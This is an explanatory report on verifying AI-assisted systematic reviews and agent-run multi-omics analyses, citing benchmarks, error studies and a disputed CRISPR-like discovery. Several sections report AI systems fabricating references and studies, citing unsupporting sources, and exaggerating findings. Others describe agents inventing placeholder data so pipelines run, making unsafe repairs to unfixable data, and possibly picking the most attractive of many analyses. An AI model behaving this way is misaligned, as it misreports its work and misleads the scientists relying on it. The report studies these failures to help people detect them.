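Recent comparisons suggest that human reviewers often do worse than AI tools. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes otto-SR, a workflow that screens papers, extracts data and rates each study's risk of bias. Its developers tested it on 32,357 citations from five systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question by a fixed method. otto-SR correctly identified 96.7% of the relevant papers (its recall), against 81.7% for graduate-level human researchers. The two were about equal in specificity, the share of irrelevant papers correctly rejected, at 97.9% for otto-SR and 98.1% for the researchers.

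Irrelevant papers vastly outnumber relevant ones, so even a screener with a specificity of 97.9% can keep mostly irrelevant papers. It would let through about 189 of 9,000 irrelevant papers. If the search had also returned 60 relevant papers, the screener would keep 58 of them, and its precision would be about 24%. The assistant in the target example kept only 60 papers in total, so it must be either much more accurate than otto-SR or much stricter, and a stricter cut-off usually lowers recall. The team can work this out from the totals before anyone reads an abstract.

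All these figures depend on human decisions that may be wrong. In the screening test, the "right" answer was whatever the original reviewers had decided after reading the full papers. If they had wrongly excluded a study and otto-SR kept it, that counted as otto-SR's mistake.

The developers also used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for careful reviews of health evidence. The tool found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the reviews, but the original teams probably missed others. Two people checked the output, and the developers then pooled the results statistically. Two reviews newly showed a statistically significant effect, and one no longer did.

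*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* found a similar gap using abstracts from 23 Cochrane reviews. On a development set of 800, the best human recall was 77.5% and the best model's was 100%. That set was balanced between relevant and irrelevant papers, unlike the results of a real search, so its precision figures don't apply to a set of 9,060. Older research found that human screeners missed fewer relevant papers, up to about 13% for one reader and 3% for two. Matching a single human screener is therefore a fairly low standard.

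This also affects the sampling calculation, because the person reading the 300 rejects may miss relevant papers too. If they recognise only 82% of them, roughly the human recall in the otto-SR test, up to about 108 relevant papers may be missing instead of 88, and recall could be as low as 36%.

People and software can share the work instead. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* includes a user study in which participants picked the 10 most promising papers from lists of 100. When a system called TrialMind had already ranked the list, their recall was 71.4% higher in relative terms and they took 44.2% less time. The study had only two participants, so these results are little more than anecdotal.

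### Errors in the extracted data

Traditionally, two reviewers extract the same data separately and then reconcile their answers to catch errors. This is one reason systematic reviews take so long. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* quotes an average of 67 weeks per review and tests whether an AI tool could replace one of the two reviewers.

The most useful evidence comes from real reviews. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared data extraction by versions of Claude, verified by a person, with extraction done entirely by people in six reviews already under way. Adjudicators assessed the results without knowing which method had produced them.

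| Result for 9,341 data items from 63 studies | AI, then human check | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Share of real data items found | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, which would be about 41 hours for 60 papers. Gartlehner and colleagues caution that time was hard to track consistently and that classifying errors was partly subjective.

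The 91.0% is the accuracy after the human check. If the same rates held for the table of 200 claims, about 18 rows would contain an error, and about five of those a major one, even after someone had verified every row. Missed items were the most common error under both methods. A reviewer who only confirms the values in the table won't find missed items, so they also need to check each paper for results that the table lacks.

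The two methods agreed on only 77.2% of items, which suggests that they often made different mistakes. For the few rows that matter most, a person could extract the value without seeing the assistant's answer and then compare the two. This takes longer than checking the assistant's answer directly, but any disagreement shows which values to recheck.

Accuracy also varies a lot with the material. In the otto-SR tests, which covered 4,495 data points, the system was 93.1% accurate and the human researchers were 79.7% accurate. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, reports a mean of 72.9%, with about a quarter of cost figures wrong. Every study in that review had at least one extraction error. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* covers the large-scale measurement of small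 molecules in the body, a field much closer to the target example. It reports about 92% accuracy for extraction and a drop in processing time for the whole workflow from about 116 hours to 10.

Time savings aren't guaranteed either. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised crossover trial, found that the task took an estimated 7.9 minutes less with AI help, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy was 100% with and without the assistant, on only 20 answers in total.

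Human accuracy was 89.0% in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues and 79.7% in the otto-SR tests, so "as good as a person" isn't a fixed standard. A team that wants to know how accurate its own table is should check some of the rows.

### Summaries that claim too much

A synthesis can be wrong even when every extracted value is right, typically because it exaggerates a finding. For example, a paper may report that a compound raised liver enzymes in rats at one high dose, while the summary may read "blocking the gene damages the liver".

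Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee analysed almost 5,000 summaries that ten well-known models wrote of abstracts and articles from leading journals. According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the models drew inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases, which was the worst result rather than the average.

An expert finds such errors by comparing the summary's conclusion with each study's own, checking the species, dose, number of subjects and any missing caveats. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* gives some idea of how long checking takes. Evaluating and fact-checking a model's answers to background questions took between 10 and 60 minutes per review. The models wrote those answers in seconds, and all the answers sounded plausible.

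### Statistics computed from AI-made labels

Some literature reviews include statistics. For example, an assistant might label 1,000 abstracts by whether they report liver damage, then test whether damage is more common with one kind of drug than another. A few wrong labels can produce a false result.

Suppose 500 of the abstracts are about antibodies and 500 about small-molecule drugs, and 50 in each group report liver damage. The assistant labels the antibody papers perfectly, but it wrongly flags 23 small-molecule papers that only mention how the liver breaks the drug down. It therefore counts 50 antibody papers and 73 small-molecule papers as reporting liver damage. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for that difference, which most scientists would call significant. The difference doesn't exist, even though 97.7% of the labels are correct. Someone who checked 100 labels at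 random would expect to find two or three mistakes and would probably be satisfied.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often AI labels lead to a different conclusion than human labels. ("Hacking" is used here as in "p-hacking", where researchers try different analyses until one looks significant.) They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from published social science. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with human labels and once with AI labels.

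The conclusion was wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and about half with small models. These figures average the error rates for hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they showed none. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. Error rates were highest for results near the significance threshold, where they approached 70%. Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in risk.

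A researcher willing to cheat could easily have produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, by choosing among these models and a handful of reworded prompts. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

They also tested what human labels add. Using just 100 human labels and no AI labels lowered the false-positive rate to around 10%. Mixing human and AI labels without a correction gave a rate of 30% to 40%. In the liver example, 100 human labels would usually show about the same rate of damage in both groups, which is correct.

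But 100 labels are too few to detect a modest real difference. Statistical corrections that combine both sets of labels brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Even 1,000 human labels, used alone, only reduced the overall risk to about 20%.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the life sciences. Judging whether a tweet is conservative is probably harder than judging whether a paper reports liver damage, and models have improved since GPT-4o, one of those tested. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject. For a new discovery, where a false positive is the main worry, 100 human labels are a safeguard that takes little work. For a safety question, the dangerous mistake is missing real harm, and a clean result from 100 labels offers little protection against that.

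### References that don't exist

Invented references can look very convincing. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examine one that AI generated for a study. The cited paper doesn't exist, but its listed authors are real, have worked together and have published on the topic. The volume and page numbers fit the journal and year, and the DOI (a permanent identifier for a paper) begins like others from the same journal.

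To check a reference, someone follows the DOI, searches the web for the title, and then looks through the journal's archive. This usually takes under a minute for a real paper. Doubtful references take longer, and some can't be resolved. *Nature*'s news team checked by hand the 100 most suspicious publications in a sample of more than 4,000. It confirmed that 65 had at least one invalid reference and found that 22 cited real work, but it couldn't settle the other 13.

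How often assistants invent references depends on how they work. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews, and nearly 20% of the 176 references were fabricated. An assistant with retrieval should do much better, but it may still copy a fabricated reference from a real paper. Zhao and colleagues estimate that by August 2025, about 0.2% of references in biology preprints on bioRxiv and 0.3% in the journal articles they sampled were fabricated, after subtracting the rate of untraceable references from before language models were widely used.

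Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references into their published versions, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

In June 2025, FDA launched Elsa, a language-model assistant that helps its staff read, write and summarise. The following month, current and former employees told CNN that Elsa had made up studies and misrepresented real research. Jeremy Walsh, FDA's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate, like other language models. Marty Makary, who led the agency at the time, told CNN that he hadn't heard those specific concerns and that staff didn't have to use Elsa. The employees were unnamed, and their accounts show that the problem occurred but not how common it was. Making the tool optional doesn't help a reviewer who chooses to use it and has no time to check the references.

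### References that don't support the claim

A real reference that doesn't support its claim is probably the more common problem in assistants that search. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup to measure this problem. They put 800 medical questions to seven models and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support from their own sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Doctors' independent assessments supported the automated results.

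Newer models still cite sources that don't support their claims, at least in general web research. For *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports and checked every citation. For the leading commercial models, the link worked at least 94% of the time and the page was on the right topic more than 80% of the time, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. A reviewer who checks only that a link opens a paper on the right gene would miss most of these failures.

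When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still generally worked and led to relevant sources. An assistant working through thousands of papers makes many tool calls, so its citations may need more checking than those in a quick answer.

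These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. A language model judged the claims and counted uncertain cases as failures. The software also applied each citation to any uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so some "unsupported" claims may be sentences that the citation was never meant to cover.

Human authors cite sources less accurately than one might hope. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that compared about 32,000 statements in medical papers with the sources they cited. It found that 16.9% of the statements were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. One paper cited a source for "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate hasn't improved over the decades the studies cover. The AI figures are mostly higher, although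 the methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

To check that a paper supports a claim, the scientist has to find the passage that states it. If the assistant quotes the passage and gives its page number, the scientist can quickly compare it with the claim instead of searching for several minutes. The scientist should still read the text around the quotation, because the sentence before it may name a different species from the one in the claim.

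### What the guidance asks for

The main guidance for people who write systematic reviews is RAISE, short for Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis. More than 30 authors from different organisations contributed to it, according to slides published by the National Academies. The first version appeared in September 2024, and Cochrane says an updated set of three papers followed in June 2025. RAISE addresses both developers and users of AI tools, because reviewers can't judge a tool if its developer hasn't published how well it performs.

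Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all set standards for reviews, adopted a joint position built on RAISE. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) makes review authors responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They should keep AI under human oversight and fully report any use that makes or suggests judgements. By that standard, the 9,000 exclusions need reporting as much as the text of the summary, because each one is a judgement about relevance. Cochrane adds that review authors must make sure AI doesn't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review.

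Cochrane is still collecting evidence on particular AI tools. It selected two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions for a study of how AI could support review work, and says that selection isn't an endorsement. Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study* also mentions March 2026 guidance on using AI at each stage of a review.

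The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on the treatments that the health service in England should offer, and drug companies send it literature reviews as part of their evidence. NICE's 2024 position statement on AI allows companies to use AI in these reviews where it adds demonstrable value. The company has to declare the use, explain why it chose the method, and keep a capable and informed person involved. It remains accountable for what it submits. NICE also encourages companies to discuss their plans with it early.

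Neither the joint position nor NICE's statement sets a minimum recall. A company that wants to claim its review is complete has to choose a target, such as 95%, and decide how many rejected papers to read to support that claim.

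## How do scientists check a multi-omics analysis done by an agent?

A scientist can check a literature claim by reading the paper behind it. The molecular rows of the target table come from measurements of 12 patients and 12 healthy controls, so there is no paper to consult when the agent reports that a gene is twice as active in diseased tissue. The scientist has to retrace how the agent calculated that figure from the raw readings, then check whether the result holds in other people and in the laboratory.

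Mistakes in this work are easy to overlook. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026), from the company behind the agent Biomni Lab, points out that unlike bad software, which crashes, a flawed biological analysis keeps running and can produce a clean plot and a confident interpretation. The checks below are ordered roughly by the resources they require, from least to most.

### Sample identity and data quality

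Each data file has to belong to the person named on it. Genes on the Y chromosome should be active only in samples from male donors, so if they are active in a sample recorded as female, the label is probably wrong. If half the donors are women, this check catches about half of all accidental swaps. Multi-omics data often allow a better check, because genetic variants in a person's RNA should match those in their DNA. In a study this small, if one patient and one control trade labels, every real difference between the groups shrinks by a sixth.

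Scientists also need to check positions in the genome. Researchers number these along a reference genome, and the numbering changes between versions, so a position from one version can point to the wrong place in another. Anthropic's *Paving the way for agents in biology* lists mixing versions among the small errors that can invalidate an analysis, along with treating partial genomes as complete.

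The scientist should also see which samples the agent dropped and why, and plot the raw readings. These checks can show that the data are usable, but not that a doctor diagnosed the patients correctly.

Agents don't reliably notice corrupted input data. In *BioAgent Bench*, Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted the input files for ten common analyses and gave each to an agent running GPT-5.2. The agent missed the corruption in three. One of these was a search for the variant behind a case of cystic fibrosis. The sample descriptions were scrambled and contradicted the instructions, but the agent ran the analysis anyway and got the wrong answer. In several other tasks, it flagged the problem and then carried on. The agent attempted each task only once, so the exact rate means little.

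Some agents also try to repair data that can't be repaired. In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, Kurjan and Cribbs tested 23 models on broken pipelines. Some pipelines had faults that couldn't be fixed, and the right response was to stop. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly refused 75% of the time and never made an unsafe repair. OpenAI's o3 made unsafe repairs in half of them, so the pipeline ran to the end on invalid data. Kurjan and Cribbs recommend file checks that run independently of the language model. For the target study, a short script could confirm that all 24 samples are present and stop the run if they aren't.

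### Study design and batch effects

A batch is a group of samples that a laboratory processes together, for example on the same day with the same reagents. Readings often differ between batches for non-biological reasons. These differences become a serious problem when patients and controls are spread unevenly across batches.

Suppose batch 1 contained 10 of the 12 patients but only 2 of the 12 controls. The disease has no effect on the gene, whose true reading is 5 log2 units in everyone. Batch 1 raises the reading by one log2 unit, which is a doubling.

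| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10 people at 6 | 2 people at 5 | 5.83 |
| Controls | 2 people at 6 | 10 people at 5 | 5.17 |

The naive comparison gives a difference of 0.67 log2 units, and 2^0.67 is about 1.6. The agent would report that the gene is 1.6 times as active in patients.

Adjusting for batch removes this. In batch 1, patients and controls both read 6, and in batch 2 they both read 5, so the difference within each batch is zero. A statistical model makes the same comparison if it includes batch as a variable.

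The adjustment makes the estimate less precise, because each batch compares ten people with only two. If σ² is the variance between people within a batch, each comparison has a variance of σ²(1/10 + 1/2), or 0.6σ², and averaging the two batches halves this to 0.3σ². A balanced study of 24 people would have a variance of 0.17σ², so the uneven layout gives the team about as much information as a balanced study of 13 people.

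If the laboratory had measured all the patients in batch 1 and all the controls in batch 2, no statistical method could separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the batch, and the team would have to measure the samples again. The adjustment also works only if somebody recorded the batches. An agent can't make the adjustment from a table of readings without processing dates, so the scientist may have to ask the laboratory how it ran the samples.

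### Choice of statistical model

A common mistake is to treat each cell as an independent sample. Suppose the laboratory measured 5,000 cells from each of the 24 people. Cells from one person resemble each other, so the sample size is 24, not 120,000. An agent that uses 120,000 will report very small p-values for genes that don't differ.

A 5% threshold would give roughly 1,000 false positives among 20,000 unaffected genes, so the model also has to correct for these. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the genes by p-value and sets a stricter limit for those with the lowest values. If the list ends at the 80th gene, that gene's p-value can be no higher than 80/20,000 × 0.05, or 0.0002, to keep the expected share of false positives in the list at or below 5%. About four of the 80 may still be false.

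This correction deals only with chance. The 1.6-fold batch difference isn't due to chance, and measuring more people with the same uneven layout would only make it look more significant.

Agents seem to have the most trouble choosing the model. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of 129 problems. The data are simulated, so the right answer is known. A typical problem has six points at which a plausible wrong choice changes the answer. Li and Ho found that AI models often noticed a problem in the data but didn't change the analysis to deal with it.

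In one problem, the agent had to estimate how a genetic variant changes the amount of a protein, which the simulated instrument measured through six fragments. Two fragments gave misleading readings that depended on the variant. GPT-5.5 removed four bad calibration runs and corrected for differences between plates, but then averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol identified two fragments that disagreed with the rest and averaged only the other four.

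Lex Flagel, a data scientist at Gencove who reviewed problems for the test, similarly says in OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) that the agents "aren't cautious enough about data issues."

A scientist can go through the agent's log, list every warning, and check whether each one led to a change in the analysis. If the log records that the samples cluster by batch but the final model has no batch variable, the analysis needs to be redone.

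### Rerunning the code and rerunning the agent

Scientists check that the numbers come from the data by running the saved code on a clean computer, starting from the raw files, and comparing the output with the table. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) lists synthetic or placeholder outputs, mostly in low-scoring runs, among the failures of agents that redid published studies. An agent might fill a missing file with invented values so that the next step can run. If the code generates those values, rerunning it will reproduce them, so someone also has to read the part that loads the data.

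A successful rerun doesn't show that the analysis is right. The batch error would come out the same every time.

Scientists can also give the agent the whole task again, which is a different check because the agent may make different decisions. Fa and colleagues did this four times per task and measured the overlap between results, meaning the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The average overlap was 0.43, at which two lists of 80 genes would share about 48. It was 0.98 for a standard comparison of gene activity but only 0.11 for an analysis of single cells. A finding that appears in just one of four runs probably depends on a choice that the scientist should look at, though a finding that appears in all four could still be wrong.

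### Negative controls

A negative control is an analysis that should find nothing. The team can shuffle the "patient" and "control" labels among the 24 people at random and rerun the whole pipeline. If most shuffles still yield hundreds of genes, the pipeline is producing false positives, perhaps because it treats each cell as a separate person.

Shuffling won't reveal the batch effect, though. Random labels spread the batch 1 samples roughly evenly across both groups, so the false difference mostly disappears and the pipeline looks sound.

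For that problem the team needs something that passed through the same batches but that the disease can't change. Many laboratories add a known amount of artificial RNA to every sample. If the artificial RNA also reads 1.6 times as high in patients, the measurement is wrong. If it reads the same in both groups, the team learns less, because a batch effect can change some genes and not others, and the artificial RNA can't reveal damage that happened to the tissue before the laboratory added the RNA. The team can also compare the two controls in batch 1 with the ten in batch 2. All 12 are healthy, so disease can't explain a difference, although two people are too few for a precise answer.

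### Other defensible choices

Competent analysts could disagree about how to normalise the readings, which weakly measured genes to remove and whether to adjust for age. A sensitivity analysis repeats the work with each reasonable option. If a gene's difference stays between 1.9-fold and 2.2-fold, the choice hardly matters for that gene. The team can also repeat the analysis without one of the patients. If the difference then falls from twofold to 1.1-fold, most of it came from that patient.

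This treatment is especially important for pathway claims because they can depend on the method. One standard method uses only the genes that passed the significance threshold, while another ranks all the genes. Phylo found that some test questions for agents had no single right answer because they didn't specify which method to use. If "inflammation drives the disease" appears with only one method, the table should record that.

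Agents sometimes do a version of this unprompted. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when unsure, often tried several methods and picked the answer they converged on. This is good practice, but agreement is much stronger evidence if the methods could fail for different reasons. Five analyses that ignore the batch would all find the 1.6-fold difference. The team should also list the options beforehand, since an agent can easily try 50 and report the most attractive one.

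### Replication in an independent cohort

The next check tests the findings in different people, ideally measured by a different laboratory. The team fixes the list of genes and the statistical model before anyone opens the new data. If all 80 genes on the original list were false positives, about four would pass a 5% threshold in the new cohort by chance, and only about two of those would change in the same direction as before. If 50 pass and change in the same direction, chance is no longer a serious explanation. Samples spread unevenly across batches are also an unlikely explanation, unless the second laboratory made the same mistake.

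Replication can give mixed results, so a scientist's conclusion can depend on which study they stop at. Anthropic describes the search for genetic variants that predict who responds to the diabetes drug metformin. A 2011 paper reported a variant whose effect appeared in two cohorts. A year later, a study of people with pre-diabetes found no effect. A pooled analysis of five cohorts then concluded that the effect was real but smaller than the original paper reported.

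A result can also replicate perfectly and still be misinterpreted. If most patients with the disease take a drug that raises the gene's activity, every cohort will show the difference, even if the disease itself has no effect on the gene.

### Laboratory confirmation

The laboratory can first measure the gene again with another technique. If it runs all 24 samples in a single batch, the false 1.6-fold difference should disappear, unless the problem arose earlier, for example because a hospital stored the patients' samples for longer.

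This confirms the reading but doesn't show that the gene is a good target. To test that, scientists have to switch the gene off in cells or animals and see whether the disease process changes and whether anything else goes wrong. This experiment can distinguish a cause of the disease from a side effect of treatment, which the previous checks could not. It still can't show that a drug acting on the gene will be safe in people.

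*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. It contrasts them with mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution at once. A company can't run experiments on 200 rows, so its scientists also use the cheaper checks to choose which few rows to test experimentally.

### How well do agents do on tests?

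Agents now score above 90% on one test of this work and below 40% on others. Mirror Physics reports the high score for its own agent, Axon, in *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence*. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, gives a more recent score on GeneBench-Pro.

| Test | What the agent does | Top score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BixBench-Verified-50 | Answers 50 short questions about real datasets | 92.0% (Axon) | Mirror Physics |
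| BioMysteryBench, difficult part | Answers 23 questions that a panel of experts couldn't | 30% (Claude Mythos Preview) | Anthropic |
| GeneBench-Pro | Solves 129 multi-step problems with simulated data | 37.1% (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenAI |
| BixBench3 | Redoes analyses from published studies, in 20 tasks | 0.48 out of 1 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Koch |

The first BixBench, from early 2025, had 205 questions. According to Phylo, the original paper reported accuracy of about 21%, and by February 2026 the best agent, Phylo's own Biomni Lab, had reached 52.2%. When Phylo examined the agents' failures, it found that some were real mistakes, such as mixing up genes whose activity rose with genes whose activity fell. Others were caused by flaws in the benchmark. One question didn't specify whether "benign" included "likely benign", and some reference answers were wrong because the original analyst had normalised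 the data twice or removed samples without saying so.

Phylo corrected or removed such questions and published a verified set of 50, on which Biomni Lab scored 88.7%. Phylo sells Biomni Lab, the top scorer, so it has an obvious interest in which questions are kept, but the other agents also improved a lot. Claude Code, for example, rose from 39.5% to 65.3%. Axon's 92.0% comes from multiple-choice questions and a majority vote over five attempts, so the rise from 21% reflects better questions and an easier format as well as better agents. Mirror Physics considers the set saturated and blames at least three of Axon's remaining errors on the questions.

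BioMysteryBench avoids some of these problems by asking about facts that someone has established separately, such as which gene a laboratory had switched off. Up to five experts tried each of the 99 questions, and at least one expert solved 76 of them. Anthropic ran every question five times. Among the expert-solved questions that Opus 4.6 got right at least once, it got 86% right in at least four of the five runs. Among those that no expert solved, the share was only 44%. A single correct-looking run is therefore weak evidence on hard problems.

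GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.7% on GeneBench-Pro in June 2026 and 32.3% in OpenAI's September table. GPT-6 Astra scored 37.1% in the September table, so the like-for-like gain is about five points, not the eight suggested by the June score. The table has no scores for Anthropic's Fable models. In June, OpenAI thought models might saturate the test by the end of the year, but GPT-6 Astra was still far from that. Reviewers estimated that each problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours. Solving more than a third of them is impressive, but a drug company needs to know which answers are correct.

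BixBench3 comes closest to the scale of the target example. Koch, of the company Edison Scientific, gave 13 models the raw data from published studies, 67 GB per task on average, together with a research objective and a plan of the methods. Each attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43 on average. The agents had to produce 138 intermediate and final files, which software compared with the published ones. Across all models, files made directly from the raw data scored 0.30, and files that needed three or more stages scored 0.24.

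Scores are lower at later stages of the pipeline, but most of the failures had already happened at the first stage. Errors also carry over from one step to the next, so a reviewer should check the earliest table of readings as well as the final list of genes. Some of the "failures" may be sound work, because Koch's software lowers an agent's score if the agent uses a valid alternative method or if the published study was wrong.

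In all four tests, the agent works alone from start to finish, so none of them measures how well a scientist and an agent work together. Nobody looks at a plot halfway through and asks why two samples are so far from the rest. Phylo compared agents with people on 15 tasks, scoring the quality of each step, but the agents and people worked separately. Biomni Lab scored 65.0, senior scientists from drug companies 68.5 and junior scientists 48.5. Review by a scientist might raise the agent's accuracy a lot if the scientist spots the odd samples, or not at all if they trust the tidy output.

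Tests by Kurjan and Cribbs suggest that small human contributions may help. When the request named the software tools to use, most models planned the analysis correctly 100% of the time or close to it. When it gave only the biological goal, every model's rate fell to between 44% and 57%, so a scientist who knows the right tools should probably name them. The tests also did not assess whether the question was worth asking, which may be the most important judgement for a drug target.

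### Real, new and useful: the CRISPR-like discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had flagged an unusual pattern of repeated sequences around a known enzyme in the DNA of viruses. The company compared the pattern to the repeats in bacterial DNA that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR. About 950 agents had worked for 21 hours, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that the agents had "only high-level direction from our scientists".

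The announcement involves separate claims that the pattern is real, that it is new and that it does something. Each needs a different check.

Scientists can largely settle by computer whether the pattern is real. In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) reports that an agent spotted the repeats by eye, so an ordinary repeat-finding program would be a useful second method. Scientists can also look for the same repeats in viruses sequenced by other laboratories. Finding them there would rule out an error in assembling one genome. As a negative control, they can shuffle the DNA letters and count how often such repeats appear by chance. Neither side in the dispute seems to doubt that the pattern exists.

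The dispute is about whether it is new, which is much harder to establish. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre says this work described the system in 2022 (Martínez Ron, 2026, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*). He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

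Anthropic says that nobody had catalogued the pattern before. It denies having learned from Mestre's conversations, and says that it didn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them. The New York Times reported this in an article that The Irish Times also published as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

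Both sides could be mostly right, since a pattern can be missing from every public database even if a laboratory in Copenhagen has known about it for four years. Dated records from 2022 would show whether the two findings match, and the agents' full prompts and logs would show how much people steered the agents. If the findings match and Anthropic's account is correct, two groups found the same pattern independently, which makes it more likely to be real but weakens the claim that it is new. If Mestre's data influenced the search, the match adds very little evidence that the pattern is real.

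A search can only show that a finding is unpublished, and even that depends on the search's recall. The Biomni run described earlier listed PBX1 as new, although PBX1 is a well-known regulator and prior work on it is much easier to find than prior work on an obscure one. In the target table, "novel" should therefore mean "not found in these databases on this date".

As of early October 2026, nobody knew what the enzyme system does. Some biologists think that question matters more than the pattern itself. *Media Monitor* mentions a widely shared post, endorsed by the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. To find out what the system does, a laboratory could remove it from a virus and see what changes, or purify the enzyme and test what it acts on.

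Proteins that Claude designed to bind to chosen targets were easier to check than the enzyme system. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. Each protein was supposed to bind to a particular target, so the firms knew what to measure. With the enzyme system, scientists first have to guess what it might do, and an experiment that finds nothing may only mean that they guessed wrong.

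## Do explanations help scientists find errors?

Checking a claim against the original papers or raw readings takes time, so most assistants supply explainability features meant to make an output easier to judge. An explainability feature is anything shown to help a person see why a system gave an output. For example, row 143, which lists the gene as barely active in the heart, might come with three citations, a paragraph of reasoning, a link to code and the label "high confidence".

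Scientists can check some of these features directly, by comparing a quotation with the paper or rerunning code. A paragraph of reasoning is harder to check, because its argument may be sound even if it had little to do with how the model reached the answer.

| Feature | How the system produces it | What a scientist can check with it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Software varies a model's inputs and records how the prediction changes | Whether the model depends on sensible inputs | Credit moves between related inputs, and a high score doesn't establish a cause |
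| Citation or quoted passage | The system attaches text it retrieved, or the model writes a reference | Whether the source supports the claim | It looks like proof to someone who doesn't open it |
| Reasoning text | The language model writes it before or after the answer | Whether the stated argument holds up | It may omit what drove the answer |
| Code and data lineage | The agent saves its programs, and the system logs the files they used | Whether the numbers follow from the data | Working code can carry out the wrong analysis |
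| Confidence score | The system uses the model's probabilities, its written estimate or repeated runs | Whether past outputs with that score were right | A wrong answer can have a high score |

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the model's inputs. For example, if an agent trains a statistical model to predict the risk of liver damage from gene activity, attribution shows how much each gene contributed to one patient's predicted risk. It explains the statistical model, but not the language model that built it.

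The best-known method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It uses an idea that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input joins the others, taken over every order in which the inputs could join. For *n* inputs, the value of input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

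The sum runs over every group S of inputs that doesn't contain *i*, including the empty group. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the model's prediction when it has only those inputs.

With two genes, there are only four predictions to consider:

| Genes the model has | Predicted risk of liver damage |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| A only | 30% |
| B only | 20% |
| Both | 60% |

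Gene A adds 20 percentage points to the model's prediction if it is included first and 40 if it is included after gene B. Its Shapley value is the average, 30. Gene B adds 10 points if it is included first and 30 if it is included after gene A, so its Shapley value is 20. The two values add up to 50, the difference between the 10% the model would predict for anyone without data on either gene and the 60% it predicts for this patient.

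The number of groups doubles with each extra gene. Twenty genes give 1,048,576 groups, so for larger sets the software samples some of them or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model. Most models can't run with an empty input, so the software also fills in a value for each "missing" gene, usually taken from other patients.

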